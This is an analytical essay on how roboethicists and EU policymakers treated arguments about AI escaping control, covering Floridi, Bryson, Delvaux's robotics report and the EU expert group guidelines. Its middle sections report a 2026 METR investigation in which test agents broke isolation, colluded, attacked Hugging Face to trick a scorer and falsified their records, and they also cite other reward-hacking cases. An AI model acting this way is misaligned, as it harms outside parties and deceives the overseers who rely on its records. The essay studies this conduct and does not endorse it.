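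In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a practical remedy borrowed from law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same rule for different reasons and leave the deeper dispute unsettled. The weapons campaign had already shown that this was possible, since Sharkey and Russell could both want a person in charge of a weapon without agreeing about superintelligence.

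## Were the reasons for setting the arguments aside sound?

Roboethicists and people who thought like them gave five main reasons for not worrying about machines that escape control. They said that machines have no goals of their own, that talk of autonomous machines lets manufacturers avoid responsibility, that intelligence needs a body, that nobody can put a probability on the danger, and that discussing it draws attention away from present harms. The point about responsibility has held up well, and it is compatible with taking the danger seriously. The others are weaker, though some were stronger in 2006 than they are now.

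Luciano Floridi is the most forceful defender of several of these objections. The Roadmap had summarised his idea of "mind-less morality". He did not belong to Veruggio's network, but unlike the founders of roboethics, he wrote about superintelligence directly and often.

### Goals without a will

Veruggio and Operto warned that words such as "knowledge", "intention" and "autonomy" can mislead when applied to robots, because they suggest human mental properties. A robot that displays an emotion is only using emotional language to interact with people. By the same reasoning, a robot has no desires for anyone to fear. Floridi made the point about computers in general in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines* (2016), writing that they have no understanding, consciousness or intuitions, and lack even the intelligence of a mouse.

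One can accept all of this and still see a danger. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop rejected the idea that advances in AI would make the human race redundant, but he thought Stephen Hawking was essentially right to see an existential danger in the widespread use of autonomous machines.

In the alignment argument, having a goal means only that a system keeps choosing actions that lead to a certain result, and tries other actions when something blocks the first ones. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including how goal-directed a system is, how far ahead it plans and how much it can affect its surroundings. Floridi should be able to accept this, since he and J. W. Sanders proposed a definition of artificial agents in 2004 that required no consciousness or free will. Wong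 (2025) objects that writers on the subject, including Floridi, assume that artificial systems can act. If Wong is right, these systems should not be called agents, but their behaviour is just as dangerous.

By 2025 there was evidence about how AI models behaved. METR, an American organisation that evaluates them, monitored the reasoning that models write out before they act and catalogued cases of models cheating on its tests. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes the cheating to misalignment, because the models knew that users did not want it and cheated anyway.

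A much larger case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It used tens of thousands of separate copies, or agents, which it meant to keep isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group.

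At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined clearly showed interest in altering those records, and about 7% falsified small parts of them. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. They were also trying to defeat a check that they wrongly believed existed.

None of this requires free will. On the simplest reading, the agents pursued a passing score, which was a stand-in for the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. Russell and Yudkowsky had described this problem of the faulty objective years earlier. METR did not study how training produced the behaviour, so this reading is partly a guess.

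The incident supports some steps of the alignment argument better than others. The agents sought information and access that would have been useful for many purposes, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. But they did not consistently protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, and others pressed agents that were nearly out of budget to do the same. One could answer that a group with a shared aim can lose members and still pursue it, but that differs from a lone machine trying to prevent people from switching it off.

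The investigation also had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but supplied free computing credits and could remove non-public information from their report. They had so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. They did not examine whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances.

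Still, more than one company saw this behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had disclosed similar cases, in which agents escaped from closed test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

Operto came close to foreseeing part of this in 2018, when she wrote that advanced robots would exchange data, software and solutions to complex problems without direct human intervention. She expected this to raise problems of privacy, personal identity, dignity, discrimination and access, but she did not list the possibility that machines would help each other do something their owners had not authorised.

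### Who answers for the machine?

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought together experts to write principles of robotics. Joanna Bryson and Alan Winfield were in the group. It agreed on five, which in short say:

1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
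2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including the right to privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users.
5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

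The group wanted to keep manufacturers from blaming the machine. Suppose a care robot knocks a woman over, and the company says the robot learned the movement by itself. If a court accepts this, the company has less reason to test its next robot properly. Bryson had the same worry on a larger scale. She noted that by 2008 the United States had about 9,000 robots in Iraq, slightly more than the number of soldiers its allies had there, while some scientists were proposing to make the robots themselves ethical. She thought robots would not take over the world, and that the danger was people gaining power by pretending that robots were responsible for their own actions.

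This is a strong argument about blame. It doesn't follow that machines are easy to control, or that anyone who says they may be hard to control is excusing the manufacturer. The keeper of a tiger can't escape liability by saying that the tiger acted on its own. English law makes the keeper liable even without negligence, because the animal is dangerous and has its own ways of behaving. For the same reason, someone who believes that an AI system might resist correction can hold its developer to a stricter standard.

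METR's response to the 2026 incident was consistent with this. METR described the agents as pursuing goals and, as a result, asked more of AI companies. It wanted them to log such events systematically and investigate the worst ones to find out what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would do or check this work.

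The roboethicists Veruggio and Operto also wanted designers to make a robot's evaluations and actions traceable, which turned out to be useful. METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face only because it had about 1,300 records of what individual agents had written and done. But some of those agents had learned to falsify their records. Investigators can't use a record to establish who was responsible if the machine can rewrite it, so accountability also requires keeping the machine under control.

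Bryson's warning still applies to the way people talk about such events. A headline about "rogue agents" draws attention away from the engineers who set up the test and the managers who approved it. The second British principle is a good corrective. The principles don't mention keeping the ability to stop a robot, although the one about safety could be read to cover it. People who think of a robot as a tool naturally assume that its user can stop it.

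### Does intelligence need a body?

Veruggio argued that an intelligence develops in a particular body and can't be separated from it. Some researchers now say something similar about language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn mostly from text. In *Beyond symbol processing*, Gahrn-Andersen (2025) describes their "embodied limits" and a gap between AI and human cognition. On this view, people learn what "heavy" or "hot" means by lifting things and getting burned. A program that knows only how words go together will therefore fail when something unexpected happens, so people have little to fear from it as a rival.

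Floridi has illustrated this with chess. A chess program will beat any human player, but if the fire alarm goes off, the human leaves the building and the program goes on playing until it burns. Omohundro had also used a chess machine as his example, but he reached the opposite conclusion. His robot would avoid the fire because it couldn't play chess if it burned.

Floridi's program models only the board, so a fire can't affect its choice of move, whereas Omohundro's robot models the world with itself in it. If the program had a robot arm to move the pieces, it would still ignore the fire. The important difference is whether a system can take its own circumstances into account when it plans, and people can test that.

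The agents in the 2026 incident did take them into account, though sometimes wrongly. They formed theories about how the scorer would judge them, divided work among themselves and warned newcomers about mistakes that might disqualify them. Prescott and colleagues were right that a computer cannot lift an old man out of the bath, but software can do a great deal of harm with only a network connection. These agents had no bodies and still gained access to another company's servers.

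The embodiment objection may still be right about understanding. A program that has never been burned may not know what heat is the way people do. Such programs may also remain clumsy in kitchens and on building sites for a long time, which would limit what an uncontrolled system could achieve without human help. But failures of present systems are poor evidence for a permanent limit. Floridi once asked an early version of ChatGPT to name Laura's mother's only daughter, who is Laura, and called its answer "idiotic". As Gahrn-Andersen points out, Floridi himself noted that language models keep learning to avoid most such errors.

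### Speculation without a probability

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, a 2015 essay for a newsletter of the American Philosophical Association, Floridi divided people into two churches: believers in "true AI", whom he called Singularitarians, and disbelievers, whom he called AItheists. He thought both were wrong. He granted that superintelligence is logically possible, but said it is also logically possible that an unknown relative has just left you $10 million. He called true AI "utterly implausible" because nobody knew how to begin engineering it or understood much about how the brain produces intelligence.

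He also agreed that people would be in deep trouble if a superintelligence appeared, but added that the same would be true if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. So he accepted the argument's conditional claim, which most of its critics dispute, and rejected the premise that such a machine is at all likely.

Part of the essay is about Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Floridi borrowed a joke from *The Economist*, which had calculated from the growth of farmed turkeys that they would be as big as people within 150 years. Many kinds of growth begin exponentially and then level off. This is a good answer to anyone who predicts superintelligence from transistor counts alone, but it doesn't show that progress will level off below human ability.

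In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), the French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia argued against the idea of a technological singularity. He attacked the extrapolation from Moore's law and insisted that a possible event is not necessarily a probable one. He compared the doctrine with gnosticism, an ancient religious current that promised escape from the material world. He also suspected the large technology companies of fanning fears about AI while offering themselves as protectors, like a fireman who starts fires. This may be true of some companies, but it would not show that the fears are unfounded.

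Winfield's version of the objection is easier to assess. In an August 2014 *Observer* article, he listed five conditions for superintelligence to become a danger. People would have to build an AI equivalent to a human being, and it would have to understand fully how it worked and improve itself until it was superintelligent. It would then have to start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice, and people would have to fail to switch it off. He considered the risk improbable, though not impossible.

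If each of Winfield's five conditions has a 50% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That would be far too high a risk of collapse for an engineer to approve a bridge. With 10% for each condition, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000, and with 80% it is about 33%. Counting the conditions therefore settles very little, because the result depends on the estimates. Two of the conditions are also unnecessary, since a machine could be dangerous without fully understanding itself or redesigning itself. With only the other three conditions at 50% each, the chance rises to 12.5%.

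Nobody can measure these probabilities, which was the critics' main complaint. The Irish Times' *The AI apocalypse* reports that Floridi compared the question to asking when an alien might arrive on earth. But being unable to measure a probability doesn't show that it is tiny. The Roadmap had itself adopted the precautionary principle, which is meant for such cases. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper on how to discuss risks in public, replies to a *Nature* editorial that had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The paper's title sums up the usual answer, that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention.

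That answer can justify too much, since anyone can invent a catastrophe. Some replies to Floridi ignored this. The Next Web (2016) called him a Mickey Mouse philosopher and objected that something can still happen even if it hasn't happened yet, which he had never denied. He wanted a reason to think the scenario was more than barely possible. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) says that something in current or foreseeable computer science would count as a reason if it made the emergence of an ultraintelligent machine even remotely plausible.

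It is therefore fair to compare his expectations with what happened. The most useful comparison is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a program and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California San Diego, reported a version with five-minute conversations, using the language model GPT-4.5 instructed to adopt a human persona.

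| What Floridi wrote in 2015 and 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|
| No program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, before 16 July 2018 | None did |
| There had been no progress towards passing the Turing test | By 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time |
| A prize-winning program could not say what was too small when a car did not fit in a parking space | Language models routinely answer such questions |
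| His robot vacuum cleaner would never book a holiday with his credit card | It still can't, but other software can |
| Existing smart technologies were not a step towards full AI | People still disagree, partly about what "full AI" means |

Floridi won his bet, and he was right about the programs of his day, which relied on tricks from the 1960s. But he was wrong to judge what computers could ever do by those programs' failures, which were no longer a useful guide less than ten years later.

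He has not given up his main claim. In the 2022 article he wrote that current and foreseeable technologies have the intelligence of an abacus, which is zero, and that adding zeros only ever gives zero. If performance is no evidence of intelligence, better performance can't be evidence against his claim. His position is consistent, because he is talking about understanding. But danger depends on what a machine can do, so his claim has no bearing on whether machines are dangerous. He had accused the Singularitarians of holding a view that no evidence could refute, and his own view has become rather similar.

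Floridi knew of the alignment literature by then, since the article cites books by Bostrom and Russell and recommends a review that explains their limits. Yet neither his 2015 essay nor his 2016 newspaper article discusses a machine with a badly chosen objective. The opponents he describes in those two pieces mostly worry about machines with minds of their own, as in films, which makes these opponents easier to laugh at.

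### Does it distract people from present harms?

Floridi came to think that talk of superintelligence was worse than silly. In 2015 he called it "irresponsibly distracting" and a worry for people in rich countries who forget about famine, terrorism and environmental disasters. By 2022 he had added that 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water. Veruggio had made a similar point when he put human rights ahead of robot rights.

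The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a subtler version in Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015). He thought the alarm about superintelligence distracted people from a loss of control already under way, in which they hand over more and more decisions to machines that can't think. Each step makes sense on its own, like using a calculator for a long sum. Someone who worries about alignment could agree with most of this, and the two dangers would probably make each other worse.

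Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

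People who read the warnings thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Whatever they had read, participants remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe did rate the impact of immediate harms lower, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the public debate should not be "either-or".

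This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. But the experiments tested ordinary people who had just read a few headlines, and critics of the debate are often thinking of research budgets, newspaper space and legislators' time. Those are limited, so a parliamentary committee that spends an hour on superintelligence has one less hour for care robots. The experiments did not measure that kind of competition, and they included nobody from the European Union.

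For roboethics itself the objection had little force. The founders had not been spending time on superintelligence that they could have saved.

### How the critics argue now

Floridi, who now directs a centre for digital ethics at Yale, has kept his conclusion but changed his emphasis. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he says that language models do with statistics what people do with meaning. In a conversation published by Public Seminar (2025), he again distinguished solving a puzzle from understanding it. A more recent lecture, announced in Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, presents AI as a radically new kind of agency, in systems that act effectively and with serious consequences but without understanding or intention. He proposes asking what kind of agents these systems are and what their growing presence demands of people, and an alignment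 researcher could start from the same question.

Bryson still objects to language that treats machines as colleagues. In a 2025 paper in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, she, Katie Evans and Scott Robbins asked whether people can really collaborate with things they have designed. They answered that a machine may have some freedom in how it pursues an end, but that a human being always chooses the end. This remains a sound view of whom to hold responsible, but it describes the machine's behaviour in the 2026 incident poorly, because nobody at OpenAI had chosen an attack on Hugging Face, even as a means.

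Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist at Umeå University in Sweden, makes a gentler case in *The AI Paradox* (2026), arguing that the more AI can do, the more it highlights what is irreplaceable in human intelligence. This may be true, and it is reassuring about people's worth, but it does not help decide how closely people should supervise a system that can do more than they can.

The dispute about probability has moved to official statements. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year, not around 2050 as people had once thought. In November more than 70 researchers asked her in an open letter to withdraw the remark, which they said relied on technology executives' marketing. Their complaint about her evidence was fair, since executives who sell AI are not neutral forecasters. But an expectation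 can have a poor source and still turn out roughly right, and the agents of July 2026 make hers look less far-fetched than it did in November.

Von der Leyen had earlier repeated a warning about extinction risk in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions that speech in a review of the unstated assumptions behind claims of existential risk. Examining assumptions this way is more useful than comparing one's opponents to a church, and roboethicists could have done this with Bostrom's paper.

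### Was it reasonable to wait?

Setting the arguments aside was reasonable in 2006. No robot could plan well enough to treat its off switch as an obstacle, little had been published on the subject, and most of the researchers polled at Dartmouth that year did not expect machines to simulate human intelligence within half a century. A field with a few dozen active members had good reason to work on surgical robots first. However, the Roadmap's explanation was weak because it covered only conscious robots. Veruggio and the other contributors could have added that they would return to the problem of faulty objectives once robots could plan further ahead.

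By 2016, when the Roadmap's ten years were over, postponement had become harder to defend. In June, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, mostly at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which illustrated the difficulties with a cleaning robot. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. If they reward it only for moving a box, it might knock over a vase on the way. These problems required neither superintelligence nor consciousness, and the robot could have appeared in the Roadmap's chapter on household servants. In December, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored higher than human players.

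In 2016, roboticists could still reasonably have said that superintelligence was far off and that their own machines were too limited to resist anyone. But they could no longer dismiss the problem of faulty objectives as science fiction.

In 2019 the remaining excuse for setting the arguments aside was uncertainty about timing. In May of that year Yorick Wilks, a British AI researcher, gave a public lecture on superintelligence at Gresham College in London. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traced the idea to Good and to Turing, who had said in 1951 that the danger "can give us anxiety". A few months before the lecture, OpenAI had announced the language model GPT-2 and at first held back the full version for fear of misuse. Language models could not yet carry out long tasks on their own, so an expert might still have expected loss of control to be decades away.

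How much it mattered to set the arguments aside depended on the work. An engineer designing a hospital robot in 2019 could ignore superintelligence because the robot would be out of use before the question arose. But governments might use general principles for AI for decades, so anyone drafting them needed at least to say what should happen if systems became much more capable.

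## What did the dispute over electronic personhood do to the question?

In May 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament included a warning that people might lose control of AI. By January 2017 the Parliament's legal affairs committee had cut the warning. The public argument that followed was about a different clause, on the possibility of making robots "electronic persons". Critics thought that clause drew too much on science fiction.

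Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist, wrote the draft. She told Weng in *A European perspective on robot law* that she was not a scientist but found new technologies fascinating. She had studied classics, worked as a teacher until 1989 and run several ministries before becoming a member of the European Parliament (MEP) in 2014.

### What MEPs cut and what they added

Delvaux delivered her draft, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), on 31 May. In one of the recitals, which give the reasons for a resolution, she wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. Without preparation, this could challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps its ability to ensure the survival of the species.

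This was closer to Bostrom's argument than anything in the text of the Roboethics Roadmap, because Delvaux did not make the danger depend on consciousness, free will or emotions. But she did not explain why a more intelligent machine would be hard to control. A reader unfamiliar with the argument about faulty objectives could easily have taken the sentence for science fiction.

The recital led to very little. Delvaux asked the Commission for legislation on developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, a horizon not much longer than the Roadmap's. She also wanted an update once robots became more autonomous than anyone could then predict, and research programmes that included short-term checks on their results. The closest thing to a safeguard was in an annexed model licence, under which designers should build in kill switches "consistent with reasonable design objectives".

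MEPs proposed more than 350 amendments. The European Parliament published the first 132 on 26 October in *Amendment 1* (2016), and at least three of them concerned this recital. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became prime minister, wanted to delete it, according to *Activities of Kaja Kallas related to 2015/2103(INL)* on Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work. The Bulgarian MEP Angel Dzhambazki seems to have wanted to keep the warning about control but make it less definite, judging by Parltrack's *Activities of Angel Dzhambazki related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Delvaux herself proposed replacing "within the space of a few decades" with "in a long-term perspective". It is unclear whether she also proposed removing the clause about control, because Parltrack's *Activities of Mady Delvaux related to 2015/2103(INL)* does not mark deleted words.

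The committee settled on a much shorter recital in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January. MEPs adopted the same wording on 16 February in the final resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to Parliament's procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

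| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing human intellectual capacity | Possible within a few decades | Possible in the long term |
| What might follow | Loss of control, perhaps a threat to human survival | Nothing stated |
| Human control | No general demand | Humans should control intelligent machines "at all times" |
| Research | Short-term checks on results | Long-term risks and opportunities |
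| More autonomous robots in future | The Commission should update the law | Request removed |
| Electronic persons | A status with "specific rights and obligations" | A status "in the long run", with responsibility for damage and no mention of rights |

MEPs therefore removed the description of the danger but added two measures that someone worried about it would want. The demand for control at all times is stronger than anything in the draft. Without the deleted clause, however, the resolution gives no reason why control might become difficult, and the same paragraph goes directly to people's emotional attachment to robots.

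MEPs also used the word "control" ambiguously. They defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". Read literally, this means that people do not control an autonomous robot, yet MEPs wanted people to control every intelligent machine. Both positions can hold if steering a machine is different from being able to stop it. For example, nobody steers a robot vacuum cleaner, but its owner can switch it off. The alignment argument is about losing the ability to stop or correct a machine, which MEPs did not distinguish from steering it.

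The committee seems to have cut distant speculation of every kind. It also dropped Delvaux's forecast of "virtually unbounded prosperity" and added assurances that the EU would not stifle innovation. But it kept an opening recital about Frankenstein's monster and the Golem, which Kallas had also wanted to delete.

After the vote, Delvaux said she was disappointed that a right-wing coalition had refused to take account of possible harm to the job market (EU Reporter, *Robots and artificial intelligence*, 2017).

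### A critic who shared the worry

The legal affairs committee had asked Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the Université d'Artois in France, to evaluate the draft. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) called electronic personhood unhelpful and inappropriate. She argued that a company can be a legal person because human beings act on its behalf. If a human being also acted for the robot, personhood would be an elaborate fiction with no purpose. If nobody did, a machine without feelings or a will of its own would have to take part in legal life alone, which she thought impossible for a long time to come. She expected insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, to do far more for victims.

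Nevejans wrote that supporters of personhood had a "fanciful vision" of robots, inspired by novels and films. But she thought the point about keeping control in Delvaux's recital was worth repeating. She cited the warnings of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and described the fear of AI as now "rooted in reality". She suggested that a new European agency might oversee research that could endanger humanity, such as work on robots that copy themselves, especially microscopic ones.

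She differed from Bostrom about the source of the danger. She feared that conscious robots would be stronger, faster, more intelligent and almost immortal, and that natural selection might then destroy humanity. She therefore wanted strict rules for any research that might make a robot conscious, but these rules would not cover an unconscious machine with a badly chosen objective.

Her ethics came largely from roboethics. She took the term from Veruggio, along with his distinction between the ethics of people and machine ethics, and proposed nine principles on subjects such as privacy, manipulation and the right to refuse care from a robot. One principle was that a person should always be able to make a robot obey, unless obeying could endanger third parties, in which case the robot should have an absolute veto. This is reasonable if the robot judges danger correctly, but if it doesn't, the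 veto lets it overrule a person trying to correct it, much like the overconfident robot in the off-switch calculations.

### The open letter of April 2018

In early 2018 the Commission was drafting a strategy on AI, and Nevejans feared that it would include legal personality for robots. Nevejans (2018), in *AI and Robotics*, asked colleagues to sign an open letter of protest modelled on one of Musk's. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, counted 156 signatories from 14 countries, including computer scientists, law professors and chief executives. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots*, written by a signatory in Utrecht. The signatories included Noel Sharkey, the campaigner against autonomous weapons, and, as Gizmodo reported, Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE's robotics society.

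The signatories objected to the clause on electronic persons. They thought its supporters wrongly assumed that nobody could prove who was liable for damage caused by a self-learning robot. They blamed this mistake on an exaggerated idea of what the most advanced robots could do, a superficial understanding of unpredictability, and a view of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction" and sensational press announcements.

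They then rejected three legal models. If the law treated a robot like a human being, the robot would acquire human rights. If the law treated it like a company, people would have to direct it. A trust, in which one party manages property for another, would still need a human trustee. The full letter, translated in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, does not mention superintelligence or loss of control.

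Sharkey was especially annoyed by Sophia, a humanoid robot that had received Saudi citizenship and opened the 2018 Munich Security Conference. He told Delcker that such shows were dangerous because lawmakers, who were not engineers, believed them.

Delvaux answered her critics on 13 April. According to Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that they had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had apparently contributed to the preparatory work. MEPs had asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status, not to create one. She herself preferred to make the person best placed to prevent a risk responsible for it.

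She was largely right about the final resolution. MEPs listed electronic personhood last among six options for the Commission to examine, and they wrote that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human. Her amendments of October 2016 also support what she said about her own preference, since she proposed adding the approach based on preventing risk. The letter's objections applied better to her original draft, in which she called for rules on holding machines responsible and mentioned rights for electronic persons.

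### Three claims that people ran together

The dispute mixed up three claims:

1. Robots should bear legal liability for the damage they cause.
2. Robots may deserve moral standing, which would mean that people could wrong them.
3. Capable machines may escape human control.

The claim about liability concerns who pays when a robot causes damage. If a care robot flooded a flat, causing €80,000 of damage, and its compensation fund held €30,000, then under one option in Delvaux's draft the flat's owner could claim only that €30,000, and nobody would have to pay the rest. Sharkey had this kind of result in mind when he called the Parliament's position a "slimy way" for manufacturers to avoid responsibility. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had not signed the letter, told Gizmodo that a cat also makes autonomous decisions, but people do not hold it legally responsible.

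Moral standing is separate from legal personhood. A court can order a company to pay damages, although nobody thinks that a company can suffer. James Hughes, a sociologist, agreed with the signatories that the robots of 2018 had no moral standing, but objected that they had also ruled it out for future robots. He found it circular to argue that giving a robot human rights would violate human rights. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, thought that machines might in principle merit personhood, but warned against giving them the vote too readily, because people can mass-produce them.

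Even if the signatories were right that the manufacturer should pay for all damage and that no robot ever deserves rights, the robot in the earlier calculation would still have a reason to disable its off switch, because neither its legal status nor its feelings affect its score. Liability might discourage a manufacturer from selling such a robot, but it would not make one impossible to build.

The letter's technical criticism has some bearing on loss of control. If MEPs had exaggerated what robots could do in 2018, loss of control might be further away than Delvaux's "few decades" suggested, but it could still happen.

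The signatories also missed a link between personhood and control. Under Delvaux's draft, a robot's fund might have received payments for the robot's services and made investments in its interests, though MEPs dropped this idea from the resolution. A machine with its own money could be harder to stop, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom had given. Nevejans already took loss of control seriously, so she could have used this risk as a further argument against personhood.

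### Did the dispute make the subject disreputable?

The dates mostly count against the idea that the quarrel discredited talk of autonomous machines in Brussels and so affected later policy. While the text was still a draft, the Luxembourg magazine Delano reported that sources in Brussels found it far-fetched, and that the Commission did not seem eager to create an agency or write a law on robots' liability. The committee cut the warning about control more than a year before the open letter. Moedas, the research commissioner, made his remarks about science fiction in November 2017, five months before the letter.

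The Commission's strategy was due on 25 April 2018, about two weeks after the letter became public. Officials had been working on it since at least March, when Nevejans wrote to her colleagues. Hansens expected the Commission to announce an ethics charter for AI by mid-2019. The charter was hardly a reaction to the letter, since Delvaux had proposed one for robotics in 2016. The EU never created electronic persons, which was the outcome Nevejans wanted, but the Commission was already reluctant before the letter, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

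The press coverage gives the idea more support. The signatories had used the phrase about science fiction to explain a mistake about liability. The Irish Times headline *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* made it sound like a verdict on the whole resolution. The danger described in TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) was a misleading picture of how advanced AI was. Someone who saw only the headlines might well have concluded that experts considered every worry about advanced machines childish. It is unknown whether any official did.

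Personhood also took attention away from the rest of the draft report. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), Winfield regretted that most news reports had led with personhood, which he called the solution to a problem that does not exist. He praised the proposed code of ethics, the agency and the demand for transparency. He did not mention the recital about AI surpassing people, although he had written about superintelligence in a newspaper three years earlier.

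Participants' later accounts do not suggest that the subject had become taboo. Sanja Dogramadzi, a medical roboticist in Bristol, said she had signed because she wanted principles to govern AI rather than a legal status for it. The signatory in Utrecht thought safety rules were more urgent than legal status and gave the example of autonomous weapons, citing a warning about them that Musk had signed. Delvaux told Delcker that she had mainly wanted a public debate and that personhood might turn out to be a bad idea. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) also described her aim as starting a discussion about liability.

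The dispute therefore probably drew attention away from the question of control more than it discredited the question. People who worried about superintelligence could still advise the Commission, which appointed Metzinger and Tallinn to its expert group two months after the letter.

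## Why did the EU's expert group shorten its passage on long-term risk?

The European Commission's expert group seems to have shortened the passage mainly because its members could not agree whether general AI was a risk at all, and they needed a text that all of them could adopt. Their draft ethics guidelines of December 2018 included a warning that self-improving AI might lose the values its designers had given it. The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 kept a short paragraph on long-term concerns and moved the examples to a footnote. Metzinger, who had worked on the longer passage, blamed industry for the weaker result. But Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group at the Commission, described a dispute in which members from the same sector, whether companies, universities or civil society, often disagreed with each other.

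### The passage before and after

The first chapter of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) ends with five "critical concerns". The first four are identifying people without their consent, AI that passes for human, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth is headed "Potential longer-term concerns". Above it, the members noted that this part had proved "highly controversial" among them and that they wanted the public's views.

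The members began by saying that all existing AI worked in particular domains and needed trained scientists and engineers to specify its targets precisely, which few people disputed in 2018. They then gave three examples of what might go wrong in the longer term: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (machines that reach their own moral judgements and act on them), and general AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. Such developments might be very unlikely, but the harm could be very great, so the members wanted people to keep these possibilities in mind and invest in reducing the uncertainty.

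In a note on general AI, the members wrote that it "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had carefully built those values in. They thought the danger came from repeated redesign, because each generation of the machine would design the next and nothing would guarantee that the goals survived. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving the original values, the chance that they survived 100 redesigns would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

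By Bostrom's 2003 reasoning, a very capable machine should do much better than 99%, because it would try to give its successor the same goals, though it could misjudge that successor. But if people had got the objective wrong, a machine that preserved it perfectly would be worse than one that let it drift. The draft passage omits this possibility and also ties the danger to self-improvement, which the rest of the alignment argument does not require.

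Parts of the draft that carried no such notice contained better material. The glossary defines AI systems, without reference to consciousness, as ones that take a complex goal and decide on the best actions to achieve it. Under human oversight, the members also required that AI systems "continue to behave as intended when feedback signals become sparser". Two years earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had discussed a similar problem, using the example of a cleaning robot whose work people can check only occasionally. Engineers could start working on this kind of problem at once without having an opinion on superintelligence.

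| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | In the main text, with a note explaining each | In one footnote, without explanation |
| Loss of alignment | A possible result of repeated self-improvement | Not mentioned |
| Superintelligence | Not named in the passage | Named in the footnote |
| What people should do | Invest in reducing uncertainty, and attach safety conditions to research on self-improving AI | Assess the subject regularly |
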